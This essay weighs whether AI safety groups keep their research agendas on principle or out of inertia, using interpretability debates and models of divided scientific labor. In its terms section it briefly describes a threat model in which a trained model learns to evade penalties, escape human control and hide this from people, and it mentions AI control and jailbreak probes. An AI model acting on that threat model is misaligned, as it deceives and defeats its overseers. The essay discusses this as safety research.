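# Why AI safety organizations keep their research agendas: principled specialization or institutional inertia

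## What the dispute is about and how evidence could settle it

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of the field focuses on catastrophes, such as AI systems escaping human control. The organizations that do this research include nonprofits, university groups and teams inside the companies that build the most capable models. Many of them stick for years with one account of how AI could cause a catastrophe and the research that follows from it.

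Some observers attribute the stability of AI safety organizations' research agendas to principled specialization. In their view, each organization has weighed the evidence and does what it does best, and the field benefits because different groups bet on different assumptions. Others attribute it to institutional inertia, in which staff, skills, reputation and funding keep a line of research going after the reasons for it have weakened. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who funds these groups or is thinking of joining one, but it is hard to tell because both predict much the same behavior in an ordinary year.

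### One decision, two descriptions

A 2025 case from interpretability shows the difficulty. Researchers in this field try to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations, and many had come to rely on sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active "features", in the hope that each feature matches a concept a person would recognize.

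In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse-autoencoder features had any practical use. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards). The team expected a probe restricted to a few of these features to handle the new jailbreaks better than ordinary linear probes, which do not use the features, because the restricted probe would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The ordinary linear probes did better.

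Other results pointed the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had initially looked promising. That paper shares two authors with the Google DeepMind report, so it is not fully independent support. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested the method on synthetic data with known features, of which the autoencoders recovered 9%.

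The Google DeepMind team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. One month after its report, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company was "doubling down on interpretability". He gave the reasons a specialist would give for staying in its field. Anthropic had made interpretability central to its direction from the start. Recent work on circuits, groups of features that show the steps in a model's reasoning, had persuaded him that a reliable diagnostic scan of AI models was likely within five to ten years. He thought the work was urgent because powerful AI might arrive sooner than that.

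AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary published the next month, describes the same commitment as something close to inertia. It says companies and institutes had spent more than a decade and millions of dollars on a series of methods that each caused excitement and then disappointed. It therefore argues that support for the work should depend on its track record, not mainly on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and like-minded grantmakers. It also suggests that the work continues because it attracts mathematically inclined researchers who want a complete, mechanical account of how a model works.

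Anthropic's decision to carry on could reflect either principled specialization or inertia. The disappointing result is itself open to dispute. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied to the Google DeepMind team that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might have done worse in this comparison, because it tested a different claim, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He conceded that people who had hoped for an exhaustive account of a model's computations probably needed to revise their views substantially. Marks had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, and the commentary recommends a rival approach, representation engineering, that its own side had helped to develop. Both sides had work to defend, so an outsider can't use that fact to decide between them.

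### Terms

A **threat model** is an account of why and through which steps AI could cause a catastrophe. In one from Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), developers train a model in environments that penalize bad behavior, and the model learns to avoid the penalty, not necessarily the behavior. Once it is capable enough, escaping human control becomes a way to cheat without being penalized, so the model has a reason to keep people from noticing.

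A **research agenda** is the set of problems and methods an organization works on over several years. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano directs, aims to find mechanistic explanations for a trained network's behavior, use them to predict how the network will act in new situations, and use those predictions to train it better. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of the field, lists this agenda's theory of change, some of the people involved, the published critiques and an estimated staff equivalent to one to ten full-time researchers.

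**Persistence** means keeping a threat model or an agenda over time, and a group can keep one without the other. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned with what people want, but remains very worried about future ones. This threat model has survived some encouraging evidence, whatever happens to the research agenda. An organization sometimes decides that the danger is as it always thought, but that its own technical work will not avert it.

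Whether an agenda has persisted also depends on how broadly it is described. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) regrouped around a narrower goal. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does, where random sampling means running the network many times and counting the results. Two people who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether ARC's agenda changed, if one describes it as "explain neural networks mechanistically" and the other looks at the particular problems ARC works on.

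**Principled specialization** means that an organization keeps its research agenda because its reasons for it still hold. Those reasons may be the group's view of the evidence, its comparative advantage (what it does better than others could), or the field's need for someone to work on the problem. **Institutional inertia** means that staff, skills, reputation, funding or habit would keep the group on its agenda even if those reasons failed. The distinction therefore depends on whether the group would change its agenda if its reasons failed.

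A team's expertise can be a good reason to keep its agenda or an excuse for keeping it. If an interpretability team's tools and training are of little use elsewhere, it faces a real **switching cost**, a loss from changing direction, and staying may be sensible. If its skills would carry over and it stays anyway, citing expertise is an excuse. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transfer well to neglected safety problems outside the field's traditional work. To the extent that this is right, an interpretability group that cites its expertise as the reason for staying has a weaker case. But the paper explains its own team's change of direction, and that team had every reason to conclude that it would lose little by changing.

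### The organizations

Five organizations supply most of the cases in this debate.

- The **Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)**, a nonprofit that dates from 2000, was for years the main home of agent foundations: mathematical research on idealized reasoning and goal-directed agents. It now puts policy and public communication first.
- **Redwood Research** is a nonprofit best known for work on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against the people who use it.
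- **ARC** is a small nonprofit that pursues the theoretical agenda described above. An evaluation group that ARC once housed is now the separate organization METR, and its work was always distinct.
- **Google DeepMind's interpretability team**, which Neel Nanda runs, sits inside one of the largest AI companies.
- **Anthropic** builds AI models and sells access to them, and has a large safety research staff, including the interpretability researchers whose work Amodei was defending.

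### Researcher, organization, field

People who argue about inertia often switch between researchers, organizations, and whole fields without noticing. Any of the three may persist with an agenda, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Individual researchers do change their minds, sometimes against their own hopes. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports a negative result, though its authors "really wanted SAEs to win." In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda described giving up his earlier hope that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models.

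An organization can nonetheless keep its agenda after people working on it stop believing in it. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical that its agenda was viable, as he explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC kept the agenda. If doubters leave an organization and believers join (a process called sorting), its agenda may never change even though everyone involved responds to evidence. Views can also differ widely within a group at one time. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Viktoriya Krakovna placed the main safety groups on an axis by how closely they expected future AI to resemble current systems, but warned that such differences were common.

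Krakovna mainly argues that teams across the field should work under different assumptions. Nobody knows what advanced AI systems will look like, so this spread of effort, or **portfolio**, makes it more likely that at least some teams will be right. Her example was MIRI, whose research she called somewhat controversial but quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. The case for a portfolio has persisted since 2017. Patel (2026), summarizing an interview in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

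Nothing in Krakovna's argument depends on why a group persists. MIRI's research would have covered the same neglected assumptions if its staff had been too set in their ways to do anything else. So a group may persist from inertia and still serve the field. (How much spread is worth having, and what happens when groups do not move as evidence arrives, are questions for formal models.)

An organization can also keep its agenda on principle and be wrong. Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labor obsolete. He persists because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover and because he puts the chance that existing methods break down at 20–30%. Since he already considers failure the most likely outcome, failure alone would not be evidence of inertia.

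The dispute over Anthropic comes partly from confusing how much the whole field should invest in a research agenda with whether a single organization should keep it. The Google DeepMind team complained in *A Pragmatic Vision* that sparse autoencoders did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, which is compatible with one or two groups continuing to study them. The AI Frontiers commentary is also mostly about how much support the field should give, and accepts that some exploration should continue. Neither claim shows that Anthropic was unable to change its agenda.

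### What an observation is worth

An observation helps decide between the two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying one's earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after the observation. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the observation is.

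Suppose a group gets a bad result and does not change course. Assume, for illustration rather than from any measurement, that an inert group would do this with probability 0.9 and a principled group with probability 0.6. The principled group's figure is high because one bad result seldom refutes an agenda. The Google DeepMind team, for example, called its own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and changed course only after several other projects had also failed. With these figures, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so someone who began at even odds should end at 60% for inertia.

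Suppose a group states in advance what result would make it abandon its agenda, gets that result, and abandons the agenda. Perhaps 30% of principled groups would do all of this, compared with 5% of inert ones. These estimates give a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of principle, which would raise the probability that the group is principled from 50% to about 86%.

| Observation (illustrative figures) | Probability under inertia | Probability under principle | Even odds become |
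|---|---|---|---|
| No change after a bad result | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% inertia |
| Change after a bad result | 0.10 | 0.40 | 80% principle |
| Names a stopping rule and obeys it | 0.05 | 0.30 | 86% principle |
| Does not do so | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% inertia |

The second and fourth rows follow from the other two by subtraction. They show that a change of course is much stronger evidence than a failure to change. Similarly, the absence of an obeyed stopping rule barely counts against a group, because on these assumptions most principled groups lack one too. A critic who points out that a group has kept its agenda has therefore shown rather little, even if the group has kept it repeatedly. Five independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 would outweigh one with a ratio of 6, but five refusals by one group are not independent. If the group has a good argument that outsiders have not heard, that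 argument explains all five.

A reader's initial belief also matters. Someone who starts out 80% confident that a group keeps its agenda out of inertia, and then sees it state a stopping rule and follow it, should still think inertia 40% likely.

Another difficulty remains whichever numbers are used, because an inert group and a principled one act the same way while the reasons for their agendas hold. The two can be distinguished only when those reasons fail, which is rare. Whether the reasons have failed is also disputed, as the exchange between Marks and the Google DeepMind team shows. Before asking whether a group responded to bad news, we have to establish that the news was bad by the group's own standards.

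### Stopping rules

A **stopping rule** is a result, named in advance, that would make a group drop or change its agenda. It settles beforehand what would count as bad news. A target is not enough, because a group driven by inertia could miss it and set another. Amodei, for example, announced that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems", but he did not say what Anthropic would do if it missed.

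Stopping rules are already in use on a small scale. *A Pragmatic Vision* advises researchers who are following their curiosity to set a fixed period, then look for an objective task on which to check what they think they have learned, and move on if they cannot find one. The Google DeepMind team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and expects the right length to vary between researchers. This rule covers a single project and is easy to follow. A rule that covered a whole team's agenda would put jobs and reputations at stake, so whether the team followed it would be informative about whether principle or inertia keeps the agenda in place.

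ARC comes closer than most to having such a rule. Christiano calls its current work a specific and falsifiable technical bet, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. ARC had earlier been willing to treat some facts about a network as "empirical regularities", which the network had absorbed from its data and which needed no explanation. Matolcsi objected that it was unclear where to draw this line. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, so it cannot attribute a failure there to an empirical regularity. He wrote that bolder answers were good news for "either succeeding or failing faster".

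This exchange supports both readings. A skeptic will notice that ARC responded to a serious objection by changing the agenda's details and making it more ambitious, and that it might do so again. But a group that mainly wanted to survive would have little reason to give up an excuse for failure, which is some evidence of principle. Christiano did not promise that ARC would stop. If the bet fails, whether ARC says so and turns to something else will help show which reading is right.

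A group can have honest reasons to avoid such promises. The chosen test may be a poor one, as Marks thought the probing test was, and following it could lead the group to abandon a good agenda. Announcing a rule also does not deserve much credit by itself, because an inert group could easily adopt one so lenient that no likely result would trigger it.

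## Models of divided research labor

Since at least 1990, philosophers of science have built mathematical models of the idea that a field gains when its groups work from different assumptions. The models show when a group that refuses to change its agenda helps its field, and when it keeps people from work where they would do more good.

### The portfolio defense as an argument

Krakovna's 2017 post contains a clear version of the defense. With its steps laid out, the argument is:

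1. Nobody yet knows which assumptions about advanced AI systems are true.
2. Research that depends on a false assumption may turn out to be useless.
3. Research groups differ in their assumptions.
4. A field with this variety is therefore more likely to contain at least one group whose work fits the systems that people eventually build.
5. So a group is worth having if it covers a reasonable assumption that no other group covers.

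The last step is the basis of her remark that MIRI's unusual assumptions made its research useful.

According to Krakovna, groups disagree about how closely future AI will resemble current systems. They also disagree about whether researchers should define a concept such as "harm" directly or let a system learn it from human feedback, and about whether an advanced system will be a single agent or a collection of parts that developers train separately. MIRI assumed a single agent. The researcher Eric Drexler had done most of the work on the alternative, and Krakovna wanted more people to join him. She advised grantmakers to keep bringing in researchers with different backgrounds, perhaps by filtering proposals for quality and then holding a lottery among those that passed.

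This argument supports an established group only while that group fills a gap. If two organizations share their assumptions, the second adds nothing to the field's coverage, however long it has existed. The argument also covers only reasonable assumptions, since one that nobody has grounds to take seriously does not deserve a group of its own.

Premise 2 is open to challenge. Krakovna herself pointed out that tests on current systems might yield general lessons even if future systems work differently. The more research carries over in this way, the less harm a wrong assumption does and the less the field gains from variety.

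Two questions remain for anyone who wants to defend a particular organization: how many people should work under each assumption, and for how long.

### Dividing forty researchers between two threats

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemistry on an April day in 1787. Until noon, the evidence slightly favors the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. That theory has a probability of 0.51, against 0.49 for Lavoisier's new chemistry. Then Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the two figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news arrives. With the evidence so close, anyone who could assign the chemists to their work would want some of them on each theory.

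Kitcher's historical cases follow the same pattern. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston after nearly all other chemists had dropped it. Kitcher accepts that this was probably unreasonable of Priestley, but thinks chemistry was better off because somebody gave the theory every chance to succeed. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift even though geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move a continent, and geologists now accept that continents move.

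To find how many people should dissent, Kitcher gave each method a return function, the probability that the method succeeds if *n* people work on it. His simplest version is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly the chance rises as people join. He assumed that the two methods could not both succeed.

The model also applies to threat models if *p* is the probability that a threat is the real one. Suppose forty researchers face two mutually exclusive threats with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and that *n* people working on the real threat avert it with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/20). Twenty people then succeed with probability 0.63 and forty with probability 0.86, so the second twenty add much less than the first.

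The best split is the one at which moving a person from one threat to the other no longer helps. An extra person on the likelier threat adds about 0.7*k*e^(−*kn*) to the chance of success, and an extra person on the other adds about 0.3*k*e^(−*k*(40−*n*)). Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives Kitcher's formula, in which *N* is the total number of researchers:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

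With these numbers, *n* is 28.5, so about 28 people should work on the likelier threat and 12 on the other.

The answer changes if both threats are real and the field must avert both. The chance of success is then the product of the chances of averting each threat, and an equal split maximizes it.

| Researchers on the likelier and the less likely threat | Chance of success if only one threat is real | Chance of success if both are real |
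|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 28 and 12 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 12 and 28 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about how large a minority agenda should be, if one thinks humanity will face only one of the threats and the other thinks it will face both.

The example quantifies the earlier point that an inert group can still serve the field. Even if the 12 people on the less likely threat have stopped thinking about evidence and stay because they like their colleagues, the field's chance of success is still 0.66, compared with 0.61 if they joined everyone else. Kitcher recognized this, and listed perseverance and personal investment among the traits that may bring a community closer to its best division of labor.

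Whether the portfolio defense justifies an agenda depends on the size of the group and of the field. In the example, having a group work on the less likely threat is better than putting all forty people on the likelier one only if the group has 23 members or fewer. In a field of 16 researchers or fewer, the formula puts everyone on the likelier threat. In a field of 400, it divides the researchers almost equally, because both lines of work have reached the point where extra people add little.

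The best number of people to assign to the less likely threat also changes with the evidence. If the threat's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the number should drop from 12 to 6, and below about 0.12 nobody should work on it. If all 12 stay when the probability has fallen to 0.1, they lower the field's chance of success from 0.78 to 0.72.

### Ambition as a substitute for stubbornness

Ambition, rather than stubbornness, might lead researchers to use different methods. In another version of his model, Kitcher supposed that researchers care only about winning a prize, and that everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of it. Crowded methods then become less attractive, so some researchers switch to the neglected one. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly explained the convention of crediting the first person to make a discovery as a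 way to spread effort across research programs so that society benefits as much as possible.

Ambition does not always produce this result. If all forty researchers work on the likelier threat, each has a 0.0151 chance of the prize. Someone who left to work alone on the other threat would have a 0.0146 chance, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's result for prize seekers requires methods whose chances of success rise quickly as workers are added, and in this example they rise slowly. With ambition alone, the field's chance of success would stay at 0.61, and raising it to 0.66 would take 12 stubborn people working on the other threat.

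Ambition also fails to spread researchers across problems when a line of research needs a critical mass. Kitcher modeled this with an S-shaped return function, in which the first few people achieve almost nothing and progress then speeds up before it levels off. Suppose ten people are enough to get everything a line of research can offer. One person would get only 2.8% of it, so nobody who cares about the prize will leave the likelier threat on their own. But if ten people left together, each would have a 0.03 chance of the prize, up from 0.0175, and the field would cover both threats. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can take their staff with them make a community more flexible.

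The director of an AI safety organization can move a dozen researchers to a neglected problem as a block, while a dozen independent researchers might never make that move together. An organization that cannot change direction gives up this advantage.

The harm from delay can outweigh the benefit of dividing researchers. In another model, about rival theories, Kitcher compared putting everyone on the better-supported theory with dividing people until one theory overcomes its difficulties and the other does not. If the theories have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and settling the question later is worth 80% as much as having backed the right theory from the start, dividing people is better only if a true theory has more than an even chance of overcoming its difficulties in time. So people who expect dangerous AI soon have a reason to prefer a more concentrated field.

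### Searching without a map

In Kitcher's model, researchers choose between two methods and know the prospects of each. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, dropped both assumptions. They simulated scientists on a grid of 101 by 101 squares, where each square stands for one narrow approach to a topic and its height stands for the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid was flat, with two hills. The scientists knew only the squares they had visited and, in some versions, nearby squares that others had visited.

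Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for how simulated scientists move. Controls ignored everyone else and climbed whenever the ground rose. Followers preferred squares that others had already explored, and mavericks avoided them. Ten controls found both peaks in 95% of runs, taking an average of 6,075 rounds when they succeeded. Ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs and took about 80 rounds. Even 200 followers found both only 12% of the time.

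Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed followers and mavericks. A population of 400 followers explored 17% of the important squares, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. They inferred that mavericks lead followers to better areas. If mavericks cost more to support, as they thought plausible, the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks. Someone could cite this to defend an unusual AI safety organization.

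Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the original code and found errors in two of the three rules. On flat ground the controls stood still 98% of the time. Followers got trapped there too, stepping back and forth between two squares, because the program let them move to a visited square of equal height when the published rule required a higher one. When Alexander and colleagues corrected the error and counted the followers' discoveries separately, the mavericks no longer helped the followers. In a population of 100, followers explored 23% of the important squares by themselves and 21% after 50 mavericks joined.

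Alexander and colleagues also distinguish epistemic coordination, in which people work on different projects, from cognitive diversity, in which people choose their projects in different ways. Krakovna's argument needs only coordination. A field could cover every reasonable assumption even if all its members reasoned the same way, provided they took account of each other's work. The argument therefore doesn't defend an organization for having an unusual style of thought.

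Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built another landscape model and recovered a benefit from mixing explorers with scientists who develop what the explorers find. The benefit appears only if scientists are not too inflexible in their choice of new topics and not too ignorant of work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the more the modeled community gains from dividing its labor. This is a problem for defenders of persistence, because inflexibility is what critics allege. The portfolio may still be valuable despite some inertia, as the example of the forty researchers shows, but its value falls if its members cannot respond to each other's discoveries.

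Weisberg and Muldoon's maverick rule does little to justify a group that keeps its approach regardless of results. Their mavericks keep moving, and they leave an approach as soon as it yields less than the one before. An organization that has spent ten years on one unpopular approach does not follow this rule, though it may look like a maverick from outside.

*Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) extended the landscape approach and found that diversity and learning from others help only when a community's problems are hard enough. AI safety problems are hard by most accounts, but they may differ from the model's problems in other ways. When Alexander and colleagues tried more rugged landscapes, they concluded that the benefit of dividing labor depends on features that researchers may have no way of knowing. These models support variety under some conditions, but they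 do not establish that AI safety meets those conditions.

### Early consensus

Kevin Zollman's 2010 paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* presents the first model in this section that deals directly with a group that keeps going after a bad result. His motivating case was research on the cause of peptic ulcers. According to Singer and Garzino Demo's *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), doctors were long divided between stomach acid and bacteria, until an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on the bacterial explanation nearly stopped, but a few dissenters continued it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that led to its acceptance.

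Zollman's simulated researchers choose between two treatments without knowing how well either works. Each uses the one that currently looks better, sees the results colleagues share, and revises its estimate. They can all settle on the worse treatment, after which nobody produces more evidence about the better one.

Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows the second figure. If researchers try the new treatment on ten patients, there is about a one in six chance that four or fewer recover, which would make it look worse than the old one. If every researcher sees this result and acts on it, they all abandon the better treatment, even though each has responded correctly to the available evidence. A team that ignored the result and tested 100 more patients would have less than a 2% chance of seeing fewer than 50 recover, so its persistence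 would probably save the new treatment.

Zollman found that a community can avoid settling on the worse treatment after an unlucky early result by sharing less information, so that the result does not reach everyone. It can also avoid this if its members' initial beliefs are so strong that early results barely move them. But if researchers both hold extreme beliefs and share little, they may never agree on the better treatment. Pursuing different treatments helps while evidence accumulates, but the community must eventually settle on one.

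This is the best formal case for a stubborn AI safety organization, but it justifies stubbornness only for a limited time. The team that keeps testing the new treatment through 100 patients is useful because its results eventually persuade someone. That benefit disappears if the team would still consider the treatment promising after 10,000 disappointing cases, or if nobody else reads its results.

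The finding about sparse communication is also less general than it first seemed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran this kind of model with other settings and found a clear advantage for poorly connected communities only when learning was difficult, such as when there were few researchers, each trial was small, and the treatments were almost equally good. In easier conditions, well-connected communities reached the right answer about as reliably, and faster. A small field with ambiguous experiments seems closer to the difficult conditions, but nobody has measured where AI safety falls.

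Models of a different design give partial support to the same mechanism. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates teams searching for good combinations of research decisions whose effects depend on one another. When teams copy successful neighbors more often, the community improves faster at first but explores less in the long run. *Better than Best* describes a similar model in which researchers who copy the best solution they can see may lock the group into a poor one. If they instead copy a solution that is merely better than their own, several approaches stay in use for longer. This is a milder remedy than stubbornness, because the researchers still change their approach, but less abruptly.

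### When one group should hold on

A group can also have good reasons of its own to persist, whatever the field needs, such as the time it takes to start again. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) adapts a theory of how animals search for food to how scientists choose projects. In its model, a scientist spends a fixed period finding out what a project is worth, then either develops it or abandons it with no payoff and begins the search again.

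A similar example shows why the length of the search matters. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 3 or 9 units and takes two years to develop. If finding a project takes one year, a group that develops every project earns an average of 2 units a year, while a group that abandons the 3-unit projects earns 2.25. If finding one takes three years, the first group earns 1.2 units a year and the second earns 1.125, so the 3-unit projects are worth keeping. The decision depends on how long the next search would take, and the time already spent on a project doesn't affect it.

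Switching costs can justify staying in a field, but sunk costs cannot, because no decision can recover them. The two are easy to confuse because the years that make someone an expert in one field often also make another harder to learn. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) applied a model to 2,094 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019 and found that the difficulty of learning a new area shaped how they moved between research areas. It concludes that specialists commit more strongly to their areas and run a greater risk of falling for sunk costs as their expertise goes out of date. A wider circle of collaborators can offset this risk.

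A group also has reason to keep its agenda after a project fails, because most projects fail even within a good agenda, so one failure is weak evidence against it. Suppose a group thinks its agenda has an even chance of being viable, and each project fails with probability 0.8 if the agenda is viable and 0.95 if it is not. The group should lower its estimate that the agenda is viable to 46% after one failure and to 30% after five.

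Whether 30% is enough depends on the group's comparative advantage. If an alternative agenda has a steady 50% chance of being viable, a group that would be equally good at either should leave after its first failure. A group that is three times as productive on its own agenda should stay until that agenda's chance of viability falls below a third of 50%, or about 17%, which happens at the tenth failure. An outsider could therefore see this second group fail nine times in a row without changing direction, even though staying was the correct choice each time.

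The weak point is the factor of three, because the group usually estimates its own advantage. A team that overrates that advantage can do the calculation correctly for years with the wrong number. Groups usually supply the failure rates too, and a team that believes good agendas almost always produce failed projects will learn almost nothing from its own failures. Critics should therefore ask how a group arrived at the numbers behind its decision to stay. Experiments on commitment, covered in the next section, give some reason to expect that people choose those numbers in their own favor.

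### Progressive and degenerating programs

A group's public record can help where its private estimates cannot. Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to read such records. He thought that scientists work within research programs, each with a hard core of claims that its members do not give up and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Sticking to the core is therefore normal, and Lakatos judged a program by what its adjustments achieve.

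Lakatos called a research program *progressive* if its adjustments predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true. A *degenerating* program adjusts only to accommodate facts that others have already found. In astronomy, the same kind of adjustment succeeded in one case and failed in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They searched near the calculated position and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they supposed that another unseen planet, Vulcan, was responsible. They never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's motion without it. When astronomers proposed these planets, nobody could have told which adjustment would succeed.

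The distinction fits part of the exchange over ARC. ARC's old allowance for "empirical regularities" worked as a protective belt that could absorb almost any failure. When Christiano gave it up, the agenda could be wrong in more ways. Lakatos would count this as an improvement, but he would not call the program progressive until some of the bolder claims had succeeded.

The fit is looser for other agendas. Lakatos had in mind theories that predict facts about nature, whereas safety research often aims to produce a tool, a proof or a safeguard. The closest equivalent to a successful prediction is a capability that the group said in advance its approach would provide and rival approaches would not. An interpretability team passes this test if its methods find a hidden flaw in a model that simpler methods miss, but not if it only redescribes flaws that others have found. But a young agenda may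 need years before it can pass, and Lakatos warned against ending new programs too early.

Lakatos also allowed that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program, since such programs sometimes recover, but the scientist must not hide its poor record. Outsiders can look for this openness in an organization. Christiano's public admission that ARC will probably miss its most ambitious goals is the kind of candor Lakatos asked for. An organization that reported only its successes would fail his standard even if its agenda later turned out well.

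The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard forbids nothing unless it comes with a time limit. If a degenerating program may always recover, a scientist can always justify one more year. Lakatos declined to set a limit because any general one would have ended some programs that later succeeded. But an organization needs a limit only for its own agenda, and can set one by announcing a stopping rule. It also knows better than Lakatos could how long its work should take to show results.

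## Experiments and natural experiments on inertia

Formal models can show when stubbornness helps a field, but not how common it is or what causes it. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have looked for its causes in companies, business students, theatergoers and biomedical researchers. None of them studied AI safety groups, but the best of these studies hold the reasons for a decision roughly constant and vary who made it, what it has already cost, or who is still in charge, which the history of a single organization cannot do.

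### Why inert organizations might survive

Inertia need not be a defect. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that it is a by-product of what keeps organizations alive:

1. Customers, funders and employees prefer organizations that produce work of predictable quality and can account for how they spent their money.
2. An organization can do this only if it reproduces its structure from day to day through routines, settled roles and agreed goals.
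3. A structure that reproduces itself well is hard to change.
4. So the organizations that outsiders support, and that therefore survive, tend to be inert.

Hannan and Freeman defined an organization's core as its stated mission, form of authority, basic technology and strategy for attracting customers or supporters. They thought organizations could change other, peripheral features fairly safely, but that changing the core discards routines that took years to build. An old organization then has to relearn its work and faces something like a new organization's risk of failure. They expected small organizations to attempt core changes more often than large ones, and to be more likely to fold in the process.

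This kind of selection can make a population of organizations more inert even if none of them changes its habits. Suppose a field has 50 rigid organizations, which never change their core, and 50 flexible ones, which often do. If 5% of the rigid organizations and 10% of the flexible ones close each year, about 30 rigid and 17 flexible ones remain after ten years, and the rigid share rises from 50% to 63%.

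Later work formalized the theory. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, derived that more significant changes raise an organization's risk of death by more, and that the risk keeps rising the longer the reorganization lasts. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, proved that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations enter. Selection favors inertia more strongly when an organization's parts depend on one another in intricate ways that its members cannot easily see.

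A research agenda is part of an AI safety organization's core, since the organization recruits staff to work on the agenda and asks grantmakers to fund it. A nonprofit that rewrote its mission every two years would have trouble keeping its staff and funders. A director who keeps an agenda after the reasons for it have weakened may therefore be acting sensibly to protect the organization. This still counts as institutional inertia, because protecting the organization's survival is different from reducing the risk from AI. A grantmaker who cares only about that risk should value an organization's reliability only to the extent that it leads to better research.

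Some of the assumptions behind these theorems fit AI safety badly. They assume a closed population, but new groups keep entering the field. A nonprofit of ten people has few interlocking parts, and the theory predicts weaker selection for inertia in such organizations. A team inside a company survives if executives want to keep it, and they may reward it for moving to whatever the company needs next.

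### Putting more money into one's own mistake

Psychologists have studied persistence in individuals as escalation of commitment, in which people put more resources into a course of action because it is going badly and they are responsible for it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, gave 240 business students the role of an executive in a company with falling income. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for development. The other half learned that somebody else had made the choice. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two.

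Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the chosen division got about $9 million in the other three conditions. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a loss put in more money in the hope of proving they were right.

The design fits the dispute over AI safety well. Staw's two groups of students had the same figures and differed only in who had made the first decision. If responsibility alone changes how people allocate money, then something besides the evidence is influencing them. A research director is in a similar position after picking an agenda, getting disappointing results and having to propose next year's budget.

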